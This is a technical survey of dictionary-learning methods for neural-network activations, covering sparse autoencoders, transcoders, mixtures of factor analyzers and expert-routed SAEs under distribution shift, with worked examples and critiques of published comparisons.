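# Context-dependent dictionary learning for neural network activations under distribution shift

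## What a feature dictionary is and what it assumes stays fixed

Dictionary learning describes data as sums of a few elements, called atoms, from a longer learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks apply it to activations, the vectors that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. Each atom is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope it corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as Hebrew script or the Golden Gate Bridge.

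Most work of this kind learns one dictionary for a layer and uses it on every input. Context-dependent dictionary learning instead lets the decomposition vary with the kind of activation, the preceding text, or the data given to the network. The main reason to do this is distribution shift, where people fit a dictionary on one sort of input and then use it on another. Whether new inputs need a new dictionary depends on what a dictionary holds fixed.

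### Activations and directions

Current language models are mostly transformers. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, a layer computes

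x_mid = x + Σ attn(x; x and all earlier tokens' vectors), summed over attention heads

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

This running vector is the residual stream, a framing that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each step is an addition, so the stream at a given layer is the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier components added to it. The activation at token 300 can therefore contain a lot of information about the 299 tokens before it.

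The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features of their input as directions in this space. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, write it as x ≈ α₁f₁ + … + αₖfₖ, where the f's are the vectors for the features present in the input and the α's are non-negative strengths. They add a sparsity hypothesis, that k is much smaller than the number of dimensions.

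The linear hypothesis is false as a claim about all features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B lay out on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose to state the claim for one feature at a time. A feature is linearly represented, for a given model, layer and dataset, if some linear map of the activation predicts it with an average error over that dataset below a set tolerance. The definition has to include the dataset because results can change with the data. For example, the same set of early word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one test of analogies ("a is to b as c is to what?") and under 30% on a larger one.

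There is a further wrinkle in the word "linear". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors aⱼ with weights zⱼ, from linear accessibility, where a fixed probe vector bᵢ can read feature i back out. Putting one into the other gives

bᵢ·x = Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ)

The probe for feature i also picks up a little of every other active feature. When at most k of m features are active, on the order of k² log m dimensions is enough to keep this interference small for linear probes, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that they cannot do much better. Nonlinear decoding can work with on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. If new text activates a different set of other features, the reading of feature i changes even when feature i is as active as before and all feature directions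 are the same.

### Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

The mathematics comes from the study of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They modelled each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions (now called atoms) and searched for functions that would reconstruct patches well with few large weights. When trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery, 192 functions became localised, oriented edge detectors much like the cells. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) then examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the usual case for language models.

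In modern notation, with the atoms as the columns of a matrix D and the weights for one activation in a list z, called its code, sparse coding solves

minimise Σₓ ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ over D and all the codes z

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most coefficients to zero. The atoms must have limited length, or the method could lower the penalty just by growing the atoms and shrinking the coefficients. Olshausen and Field alternated between finding the best coefficients for the current image and slightly adjusting the basis functions to lower the average loss. The assumption at issue here is that the coefficients change from image to image while all images share the same basis functions.

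Deng and colleagues tested whether language model activations have a sparse structure. They applied sparse coding to token embeddings from several model families and to every layer of four small BERT models run on Wikipedia abstracts, and found that the activations were clearly sparser than control data. This is decent evidence that a sparse dictionary exists for encyclopedia prose, but it doesn't show whether the same dictionary would work for chat logs.

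Solving for the best code afresh for every activation is slow, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that search with a single network layer. In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer. Speed was one motive. The other was a worry that classical algorithms are too strong, and might dig out features that the model itself has no means of reading. The standard form, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give it, is

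z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)  (encoder)

x̂ = Dz + b  (decoder)

where W is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, as before. One side effect of the penalty is that it shrinks every coefficient. If the atoms are at right angles and the true coefficient is a, the cheapest value is a − λ/2.

Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage with TopK, an encoder that keeps the k largest entries of W(x − b) and zeroes the rest, so the loss no longer needs the penalty term. They trained a dictionary of 16 million atoms this way on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute, so a dictionary can miss a lot even without distribution shift.

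TopK assumes that every activation contains the same number of features, k. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, relax this by fixing the number of active atoms across a whole batch, so that some tokens can use more atoms than others. The choice of k can also affect how many features TopK recovers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

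The encoder also fixes in advance what shape a concept can have. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU atom is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate only concepts that such a boundary separates. TopK atoms compete and divide the space by angle.

An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, with the loss ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. A transcoder therefore describes a computation rather than a state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out that a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate, while an SAE can work on the residual stream directly. However, a transcoder may find better atoms. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that the true output vectors of its MLP are known, and the transcoder's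 atoms matched those vectors 52.6% more closely than the SAE's did.

Neither method returns a unique dictionary, though, which complicates comparisons between datasets. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for atoms that recur when training starts from another random seed. In a transcoder with about 32,000 atoms, about 9,800 had a strong match in the other run, and most of those tracked a single MLP neuron. In one with a million atoms, about 22,000 had a strong match. A dictionary trained on code may therefore differ from one trained on prose for reasons other than the data. Two runs on the same prose would also differ, and that difference is the sensible baseline.

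### What stays fixed, and what could vary

After training, W, D and the offsets are fixed, and only the code z depends on the input. Training sets these constants to make the average error small over one distribution of activations, but the error may still be large in regions with little training data.

Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs used for fitting and the inputs met later, such as a change from prose to code, from English to Korean, or from single questions to long conversations. Within one text, a sequence of activations is stationary if its statistics do not depend on position, so the average, the spread and the correlation between activations ten tokens apart are the same near the start as near the end. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard SAEs treat codes at different positions as independent, and found that these correlations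 do change with position in real models. When stationarity fails, reading further into a document is itself a kind of distribution shift. Gao and colleagues, for instance, used contexts of 64 tokens throughout, so the second page of an essay is beyond any position used to fit their autoencoders.

A context-dependent method replaces the constants with quantities that depend on some context s:

x ≈ b_s + D_s z

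The context can be a location in activation space, the expert that ran (in systems where a router picks a few sub-networks for each input), the earlier tokens, or the dataset in use. When the context is a location, each region of activation space gets its own local model. The activation x alone determines which region it lies in, so the collection of local models is still one fixed function of x. Earlier tokens and the identity of the dataset, though written in the same notation, can supply information that x lacks.

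### Three things that can change

If a dictionary learned on prose does badly on program code, one possible explanation is that different atoms are active. The nonzero entries of z are then in different positions, but D is still correct, or would be with better training. Even in this case, an inactive atom does not prove that its concept is absent. For example, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe absorption, where a more specialised atom activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

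Alternatively, the directions themselves may have changed. The model may still represent negation, for example, but along a vector at an angle to the old one. A dictionary atom 30 degrees away from the new vector captures only cos² 30°, or three quarters, of its squared length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can move across layers or languages.

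The hardest change to see is when an atom keeps its direction but its meaning or effect changes. Bricken and colleagues say that the features of a useful decomposition should account for much of what the layer does, and that people should be able to tell when each feature is active and how it affects later layers. A description of when a feature is active, or of its effect, can fail on new data. An atom that fires on quoted speech in a novel might also fire on text strings in a program. Its effect can differ because later layers are nonlinear. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the influence of one SAE feature on another through an MLP depends on the MLP's derivative, which varies from input to input.

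Reconstruction error cannot detect a changed effect. That takes an intervention, and Lamsiyah and colleagues give a form that edits the code from z to z′ while keeping whatever the dictionary failed to capture:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

The cruder alternative is to replace x with b + Dz′, which also deletes the part of x that the dictionary doesn't capture. On unfamiliar inputs that part is likely to be large, and the effect of deleting it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

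### Four atoms, two kinds of text

Suppose activations have four dimensions and the dictionary consists of four orthogonal unit vectors, d₁ to d₄. Activations from prose combine d₁ and d₂ in varying positive amounts, and those from program code combine d₃ and d₄ in the same way. A typical prose activation might be 3d₁ + d₂, and a code activation 2d₃ + 5d₄.

The active subspace of a dataset is the span of the few directions that carry most of the squared length of its activations. For prose it is the plane through d₁ and d₂, and for code the plane through d₃ and d₄. A common way to compare two subspaces is to measure the size of the difference between their projectors, the matrices that project any vector perpendicularly onto each subspace. Here P = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ and Q = d₃d₃ᵀ + d₄d₄ᵀ. In terms of the four atoms, P − Q has 1, 1, −1, −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The square root of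 the sum of its squared entries is √4 = 2, the largest possible distance between two planes, so by this measure nothing carries over from prose to code.

Suppose a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 has the four atoms as its decoder, their transpose as its encoder and no offsets. It encodes the prose activation as (3, 1, 0, 0) and the program activation as (0, 0, 2, 5), and it reconstructs both exactly. The same dictionary works for both kinds of text, with a different pair of active atoms for each. Even a complete change of subspace therefore does not prove that the model needs a new dictionary.

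The example assumes a dictionary trained on both kinds of text. Training only on prose would not push an SAE to learn d₃ or d₄, because no prose activation has a component along them. With only d₁ and d₂, the SAE would reconstruct none of the program activation. Adding two atoms would fix this without changing the existing ones.

An unchanged subspace can also be misleading. Suppose legal text uses the directions (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2. They span the same plane as the prose directions, so the projector distance is 0. But an activation along the second direction needs a negative coefficient on d₂, so an encoder restricted to non-negative coefficients loses half of the activation's squared length. An activation along (d₁ + d₂)/√2 is reconstructed exactly, but it takes two active atoms to encode what the model represents as one direction. And if some later layer responded to d₁ in prose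 but not in legal text, neither the projector distance nor the reconstruction error would show the difference.

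## Mixtures of factor analyzers, which model each region separately

A sparse autoencoder describes every activation with the same list of directions, measured from the same origin. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) instead divide activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of its own. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied to language models before.

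### The 1996 method

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. A psychologist might explain scores on twenty school tests by two or three underlying abilities, plus noise specific to each test. Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, combined this with clustering, so that each cluster gets its own factors. They argued for doing both at once because each affects the other. Different measurements may be correlated in different clusters, so the right factors depend on the cluster, and how far apart two clusters look depends on the directions in which each one spreads.

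Earlier researchers had fitted a separate principal component analysis (PCA) to each region, with some success at recognising characters and faces. PCA finds the directions along which data vary most, but it does not define a proper probability density. A point's reconstruction error stays the same however far it moves from the centre along a principal direction. Factor analysis defines a density, which matters for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

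Ghahramani and Hinton fit the model with expectation–maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first computes, for every data point, the probability that each component produced it and the expected values of the factors. The second solves linear equations for the centres, directions and noise that best fit those values. Ghahramani and Hinton left open how many components and factors to use, and suggested trying several values on held-out data. Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, later gave an algorithm that infers both numbers, but Shafran and colleagues set them by hand.

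### Do activations form clusters?

The method suits language models only if activations form clusters and the variation within each cluster has few dimensions. The evidence for clustering is fairly good. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) cites work in which the vectors for words in context form separate regions for verbs, nouns and punctuation, for entities such as nationalities and dates, and even for different senses of one word. It also found that clusters do not always share their dominant directions, which is a reason to give each cluster its own directions rather than use one shared set with a different offset for each cluster.

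The evidence for few local dimensions is more mixed. *MAST* (2026) studied a model that handles images and text, and again found local clusters. Within each cluster, 17 of 4,096 directions held at least 90% of the variance of the steering vectors, which are added to an activation to change the model's behaviour. This result covers only the steering vectors, so the activations themselves could spread over many more dimensions.

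Shafran and colleagues compared the reconstruction error of MFA, with ten directions per region, to that of K-means, a clustering method that replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. The squared error of K-means was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high, so the ten local directions removed roughly a quarter to a third of the error that the centres left behind. Ten random directions in Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2,304 dimensions, would remove less than half a percent on average. The variation within a region is therefore spread very unevenly across directions, but most of it still lies outside the ten that MFA used.

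### The model step by step

Suppose each activation comes from one of K components, and from component k with probability π_k. Given the component,

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the region's centre, or centroid. The R columns of the matrix W_k, called loadings, are the region's own directions. W_k corresponds to an SAE's decoder D, not its encoder W. The R factor values in z come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and identity covariance I. The noise ε has a separate variance for each coordinate, and these variances form a diagonal matrix Ψ that all components share.

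Since z and ε are independent, the covariance of activations in component k is

C_k = W_k E[zzᵀ] W_kᵀ + E[εεᵀ] = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

A factor analyzer needs far fewer parameters than a general covariance matrix. For an activation with 4,096 dimensions, a general matrix has about 8.4 million free entries per component, while ten loading vectors have 40,960.

The density of an activation adds up the components:

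p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k)

where N(x; μ, C) is the Gaussian density, proportional to exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)) divided by the square root of C's determinant. Shafran and colleagues fit all the parameters together by gradient descent on the average of −log p(x). Bayes' rule then gives the responsibility of component k, the probability that it produced x:

r_k(x) = π_k N(x; μ_k, C_k) / Σ_j π_j N(x; μ_j, C_j)

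To find the coordinates of x within component k, take the most probable z. This is the z that minimises

½‖z‖² + ½(x − μ_k − W_k z)ᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k − W_k z)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ẑ_k = (I + W_kᵀΨ⁻¹W_k)⁻¹ W_kᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ_k)

The distribution of z given x is Gaussian, so ẑ_k is also its mean. The I inside the first bracket comes from the ‖z‖² term and pulls the coordinates towards zero, much as the sparsity penalty shrinks an SAE's coefficients. Finally, the reconstruction weights each component's version by its responsibility:

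x̂ = Σ_k r_k(x)(μ_k + W_k ẑ_k)

One can write this as a fixed matrix of all the centroids and loadings, multiplied by a code. With 8,000 components and ten loadings each, the matrix has 88,000 columns. MFA therefore still has one fixed dictionary, but it differs from an SAE in the combinations of atoms that can be active. A TopK autoencoder can combine any k atoms, whereas in MFA a loading is active only to the extent that its own centroid is. MFA uses Bayes' rule to determine which region applies, while some other methods learn a router.

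The data do not determine the individual loadings. Let Q be any R-by-R rotation, so that QQᵀ = I. Replacing W_k with W_k Q gives the covariance W_k QQᵀW_kᵀ + Ψ, which equals the original W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ. Every activation then has the same density under both versions, so no amount of data could favour one of them. The data can determine the span of W_k and how widely activations spread in each direction within it. Replacing the atoms d₁ and d₂ with (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 changes an SAE's dictionary, as the legal text in the four-atom example showed, but making the same replacement among the loadings leaves the model unchanged. So we can ask whether a region's subspace has rotated on new data, but not whether a single loading has.

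### Two regions in the plane

Take two components with equal weights and Ψ = I. The first has centroid μ₁ = (4, 0) and loading W₁ = (0, 2)ᵀ, so its region is a vertical ellipse. The second has μ₂ = (0, 4) and W₂ = (2, 0)ᵀ, a horizontal ellipse. The covariances are

C₁ = [1 0; 0 5] and C₂ = [5 0; 0 1]

Consider the activation x = (4, 2). It differs from μ₁ by (0, 2), so the squared distance in the exponent is 0²/1 + 2²/5 = 0.8. It differs from μ₂ by (4, −2), which gives 4²/5 + 2²/1 = 7.2. Both determinants are 5 and cancel, so

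r₁ = e^(−0.4) / (e^(−0.4) + e^(−3.6)) ≈ 0.96

The coordinate within component 1 is ẑ₁ = (1 + 4)⁻¹ × 2 × 2 = 0.8, so the component reconstructs the activation as (4, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (4, 1.6). The second entry is below 2 because of the shrinkage. The weighted average of this and component 2's reconstruction, (3.2, 4), which has a weight of 0.04, is (3.97, 1.69).

The same calculation for some other points gives:

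| Activation | r₁ | Density p(x) | Reconstruction | Length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 0.96 | 0.025 | (3.97, 1.69) | 0.3 |
| (4, 4) | 0.5 | 0.014 | (3.6, 3.6) | 0.6 |
| (−4, −4) | 0.5 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | (0.4, 0.4) | 6.2 |
| (4, −20) | almost exactly 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | (4, −16) | 4.0 |

At (4, 4) the two regions overlap, so an even split is a fair description. The split is also even at (−4, −4), where neither component fits, because responsibilities must add up to 1 and so only compare the components with each other. For the same reason, a confident assignment doesn't mean that a component fits well. At (4, −20) the first component has practically all the responsibility because the second fits even worse. The density is higher at the familiar points than at the unfamiliar ones by about fourteen orders of magnitude or more.

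### What the likelihood can and cannot reveal

A distribution shift could affect different parts of this model. The regions may stay the same while their frequencies change. Suppose 99% of new inputs come from component 2, and someone updates the weights to 0.01 and 0.99. The responsibility of component 1 at (4, 2) then falls from 0.96 to 0.20, although no centroid or loading has changed. With thousands of dimensions, the components' densities usually differ by so much that the weights matter less. Activations in a known region may also start to vary in new directions. The centroid may then still be right while W_k is wrong, and activations off the old subspace get a low density. New inputs might also fill an area that no component covers, like the one around (−4, −4). None of these quantities would change if only the way later layers use a region changed.

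Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that MFA may assign an activation from a rare or new region to the nearest component even if none fits well, and that the reconstruction error will then be high. Adding components helps cover the training distribution but does not guarantee coverage outside it. They report no test on shifted inputs.

The model's likelihood can be used directly to detect anomalies. As a baseline, *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) fits a simpler Gaussian mixture to residual-stream activations from safe inputs and scores new activations by −log p(x). However, even a perfect density estimate does not guarantee good anomaly detection, according to *Machine Learning* (2025).

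One reason appears even with a single Gaussian that has d independent coordinates of variance 1. Its samples lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, where the log-density is about d/2 higher than at a typical sample, or about 2,048 higher in 4,096 dimensions. An activation exactly at the centre would be extremely unusual, yet judged by its density it would seem more familiar than practically all of the training data. A sensible alarm would therefore also flag densities that are too high.

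### What the regions contain

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve mixtures on the residual streams of two open language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, at about one third and two thirds of each model's depth. The mixtures had roughly 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 components, with ten loadings each. Each training run used 100 million activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text. They initialized the centroids by running k-means on 4 million activations. Random initialization gave worse fits, so the likelihood has local optima, and a different initialization may well divide the space differently.

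To interpret the regions, Shafran and colleagues had GPT-5-mini label 50 components from each mixture, using 25 passages where each component's density was high. Some regions were narrow, covering a single token or pattern, such as the word "National". Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of components. It grew a lot in Gemma, but Llama's regions stayed mostly broad even with 32,000 components. Shafran and colleagues conclude that Gemma's activations cluster mainly by token and Llama's more by meaning. If so, an unfamiliar topic written in ordinary words would probably fall in familiar regions of Gemma, and its novelty would appear in the local coordinates. In Llama, the same text would be more likely to fall between regions.

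Interventions show that the centroid and loadings have different effects. Moving an activation towards the film-genre centroid made words like "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely as the next token. One loading then promoted "fantasy" and "RPG", and another promoted "detective" and "spy". In the region for "National", the centroid promoted words such as "Association" and "Museum", while separate loadings promoted sports leagues and government bodies.

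GPT-5-mini also labelled each loading, using the twelve passages at each extreme of its coordinate. Loadings in narrow regions more often tracked form, such as punctuation or capital letters, while loadings in broad regions more often tracked meaning. These labels are shaky, because human annotators agreed with each other only modestly on a sample of 58 loadings (a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Any rotation of the loadings also fits equally well, so another training run could produce different loadings with different labels.

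A concept can also span several regions. In one neighbourhood, separate components for happiness, surprise and other feelings together covered emotions. For 670 components from the 8,000-component mixtures, a language model judged whether the three nearest components shared the same theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. The rate for randomly chosen components would help in interpreting these figures. Even without it, finding "emotion" in an MFA will probably take several components.

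### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues compared reconstruction on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, using existing public SAEs. This was hardly a change of distribution, as The Pile includes Wikipedia. The mean squared errors were:

| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1K | MFA, 8K | MFA, 32K | K-means, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
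| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

They write that the SAEs did better in all settings, but this is true in only eight of the twelve comparisons they report. The largest mixture narrowly beat the SAE at Gemma's layer 18, and every mixture had a far lower error at Llama's layer 8. The Llama result is weak evidence for the mixtures, because plain K-means also beat the SAE there by a factor of more than four, which suggests a problem with that SAE or with the scaling of its inputs.

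The most striking number in the paper is about interpretability. For a reconstruction that is a sum of terms v₁ + v₂ + …, the interpretability fraction is the share of the terms' total length that belongs to interpretable terms:

IF = Σ ‖v_i‖ over interpretable terms / Σ ‖v_i‖ over all terms

On 50 activations per method, MFA averaged 0.96 and SAEs averaged 0.29. The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that MFA's explanations are more than three times as interpretable.

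The interpretability tests differed between the two methods. An SAE atom counted as interpretable if a language model judged its published description, from the online database Neuronpedia, relevant to the passage. MFA's centroid also had a written description, but its other term, W_k ẑ_k, did not need one. Graduate students looked at the ten passages in the same region with the closest coordinates and the ten with the most distant, and passed the term if the activation shared a concept with the near group that was absent or much weaker in the far group. This is a reasonable test of whether the local coordinates are organised, but it is easier to pass than a test of a fixed description written in advance, and many SAE atoms would probably pass it too.

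MFA also has only two terms here, while an SAE usually has dozens, so a single judgment about the centroid determines most of MFA's score. In the two-region example, the centroid has length 4 and the local term has length 1.6, so a meaningful centroid would give a score of at least 4/5.6, or 0.71, even if the local term were meaningless. Some of the centroid's length may also come from the average that all activations share. That average is part of every centroid, whereas an SAE can put it in the constant offset b, which the formula leaves out. The fraction also excludes the part of the activation that a method fails to reconstruct, which at Gemma's layer 6 was larger for every mixture than for the SAE.

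A fairer comparison would apply the near-and-far test to both methods and report how the score grows with the number of terms. The existing comparison shows that an activation's region is usually easy to name and accounts for much of the activation's length, which is useful for quickly describing an unfamiliar activation. It doesn't show that the regions are better units for explaining what the model computes.

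### Localization

Interventions are a better test of that. Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from a public benchmark that measure whether a method can isolate one variable inside the model and change it. In RAVEL, the variable is a fact about an entity. For example, the method has to change the continent that the model associates with a city without changing the language. MCQA uses multiple-choice questions, and the variable is a pointer to the position of the correct answer.

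The table below shows accuracies in percent. "Masking" learns which of the model's own coordinates to change. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the best subspace for the variable from labelled examples. For MFA, a learned mask chose among the centroids and loadings.

| Model | Task | MFA | SAE | PCA | Masking | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 85.7 | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
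| | Language | 64.0 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 60.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | MCQA | 80.2 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 81.6 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 67.3 | 56.8 | 57.0 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 62.8 | 57.6 | 54.0 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | MCQA | 70.5 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs in all eight rows, masking in five, and DAS only on the two continent tasks. For each layer, Shafran and colleagues fitted small new mixtures to the benchmark's own training inputs instead of using the large ones trained on The Pile. They tried 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, and reported the best setting. The SAEs, by contrast, were large and general-purpose. So MFA's lead may come partly from fitting the decomposition to the benchmark's data, rather than from regions working better than directions.

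Two further experiments tested what the regions contribute. In Gemma, restricting the mask to centroids left the RAVEL scores almost unchanged, at 86, 64 and 59, but cut MCQA from 80 to 39. Location is enough to carry an entity's continent, while the answer pointer needs the variation inside regions. Shafran and colleagues then replaced the mixture with a single factor analyzer of the same rank, which has no regions, and it matched MFA on RAVEL. The same facts about entities can therefore be described either as locations or as coordinates along a few global directions, and the benchmark can't establish which description is right.

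On MCQA, the single analyzer reached only 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama. They read this as support for local structure. But PCA also uses a single global set of directions, and it scored 77.9% and 74.3%, close to MFA in Gemma and ahead of it in Llama. The single analyzer had at most 50 directions, while the mixture had 25 or 50 for each of at least 100 components. It may have failed because it had too few directions, not because they were global. Testing a global analyzer with as many directions as PCA would show which explanation is right.

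### Steering

To steer a model with MFA, one moves an activation part of the way towards a centroid:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ_k

with α between 0 and 1. The usual method for an SAE adds a multiple of an atom to x instead. The difference follows from what each object is. A centroid is a place, so adding it to an activation that is already far from the origin overshoots. In a side experiment on 100 centroids in Gemma, moving towards them scored 0.24 on average and adding them scored 0.124. For SAE atoms, adding was slightly better, at 0.195 against 0.177.

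In the main experiment, Shafran and colleagues steered continuations of "I think that" with 250 random centroids or atoms per setting. They tried 15 strengths, generated eight completions for each, and had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the text matched the concept and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength. For SAE atoms, they also tried the opposite direction and kept the better result.

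MFA's median score was about twice that of the SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. Adding more components did not consistently raise the score. MFA's advantage came entirely from matching the concept better. Its fluency was often lower, at 0.84 to 0.87 in Gemma's early layer compared with 0.97 for the SAE. The two methods' concept descriptions came from different sources, so some of the gap could reflect better descriptions.

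MFA mostly beat one supervised method, the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average on text about the concept. Two other supervised methods did better than every unsupervised one, including MFA. ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and prompting tells the model what to write about. MFA's advantage is that it proposes concepts without labels, but it isn't the best tool for someone who already knows which concept they want.

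Independent results from Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) support part of this. In *MAxBench*, they studied concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew random points from a method's representation of a concept, moved activations towards these points, and scored the resulting text for relevance, fluency, variety and how well it followed the original instruction. For MFA, they trained mixtures with 9,000 components and used the single component whose responsibility best separated the concept from other text.

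On Gemma-3-1B, MFA scored 1.40 out of 2 and SAEs scored 0.99. Methods that fit a single subspace and an offset to examples of the concept scored 1.54 to 1.59. A cruder baseline, which samples in all directions around the concept's average activation, scored 1.39. So in this small model, nearly all of MFA's success could come from a good centre and little from the loadings. The crude baseline did much worse in the three larger models, where directions seem to matter more.

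Appapogu and colleagues also located each concept using examples that left out some of its members, or whole categories such as reptiles. For countries, text steered with MFA on Gemma-3-1B mentioned 65 countries or similar entities that were not among the examples, compared with 24 for SAEs and 26 to 36 for the fitted subspaces. For plants, MFA produced fewer new mentions than SAEs, 46 compared with 59. This tests whether a region extends to new members of a concept, which is narrower than testing whether it still applies when the kind of text changes.

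MFA's scores also varied widely between models. For days of the week, it scored between 1.34 and 1.55 on three of the models but only 0.32 on Llama-3.1-8B, where SAEs scored 1.40. The rule of one component per concept may explain the low score, since related meanings often spread over several neighbouring regions. If the days are spread out this way in Llama, a single component would miss most of them, and a fair test would draw points from all of those regions.

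## Sparse autoencoders divided among experts

A mixture of factor analyzers routes each activation softly, giving every region a responsibility between 0 and 1. Other methods use hard routing. They divide the dictionary among several small networks, called experts, and a router picks the few that process each activation. Atoms in the other experts stay inactive, even if they would fit the activation well.

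Researchers can train the router along with the dictionary or use one from the language model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which replace a layer's MLP with a set of smaller ones and run only a few of them on each token. A router trained with the dictionary only helps describe the activations, and under distribution shift it can send an activation to an expert that lacks the right atoms. The model's own router determines which weights run, so when its choices change, the model's computation changes too.

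### A router that saves computation

Most of the cost of training a large TopK autoencoder lies in the encoder, which has to score every atom to find the k that it keeps. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced this cost by splitting the atoms among N expert SAEs. Each expert has its own encoder W_i and decoder D_i, and a router with weights R and offset r chooses one of them:

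p(x) = softmax(R(x − r))

i = the expert with the largest p_i(x)

x̂ = p_i(x) D_i TopK(W_i(x − b)) + b

The softmax turns the router's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The factor p_i(x) in the last line lets gradient descent train the router. A tiny change in R usually doesn't change which expert is chosen, so the choice alone provides no useful gradient, but p_i(x) changes smoothly with R.

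The loss also includes a balancing term, N Σ f_i P_i, where f_i is the share of a batch that goes to expert i and P_i is the average probability the router gives it. The term equals 1 when inputs are divided equally among the experts and N when the router sends every input to one expert with probability 1. This keeps all the experts in use, but it also stops them from matching the natural contexts in the data, because those contexts vary a lot in frequency.

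For activations with 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 24,576 atoms, an ordinary encoder does about 18.9 million multiplications per activation. Dividing the dictionary among 16 experts reduces this to about 1.2 million, plus 12,288 for the router.

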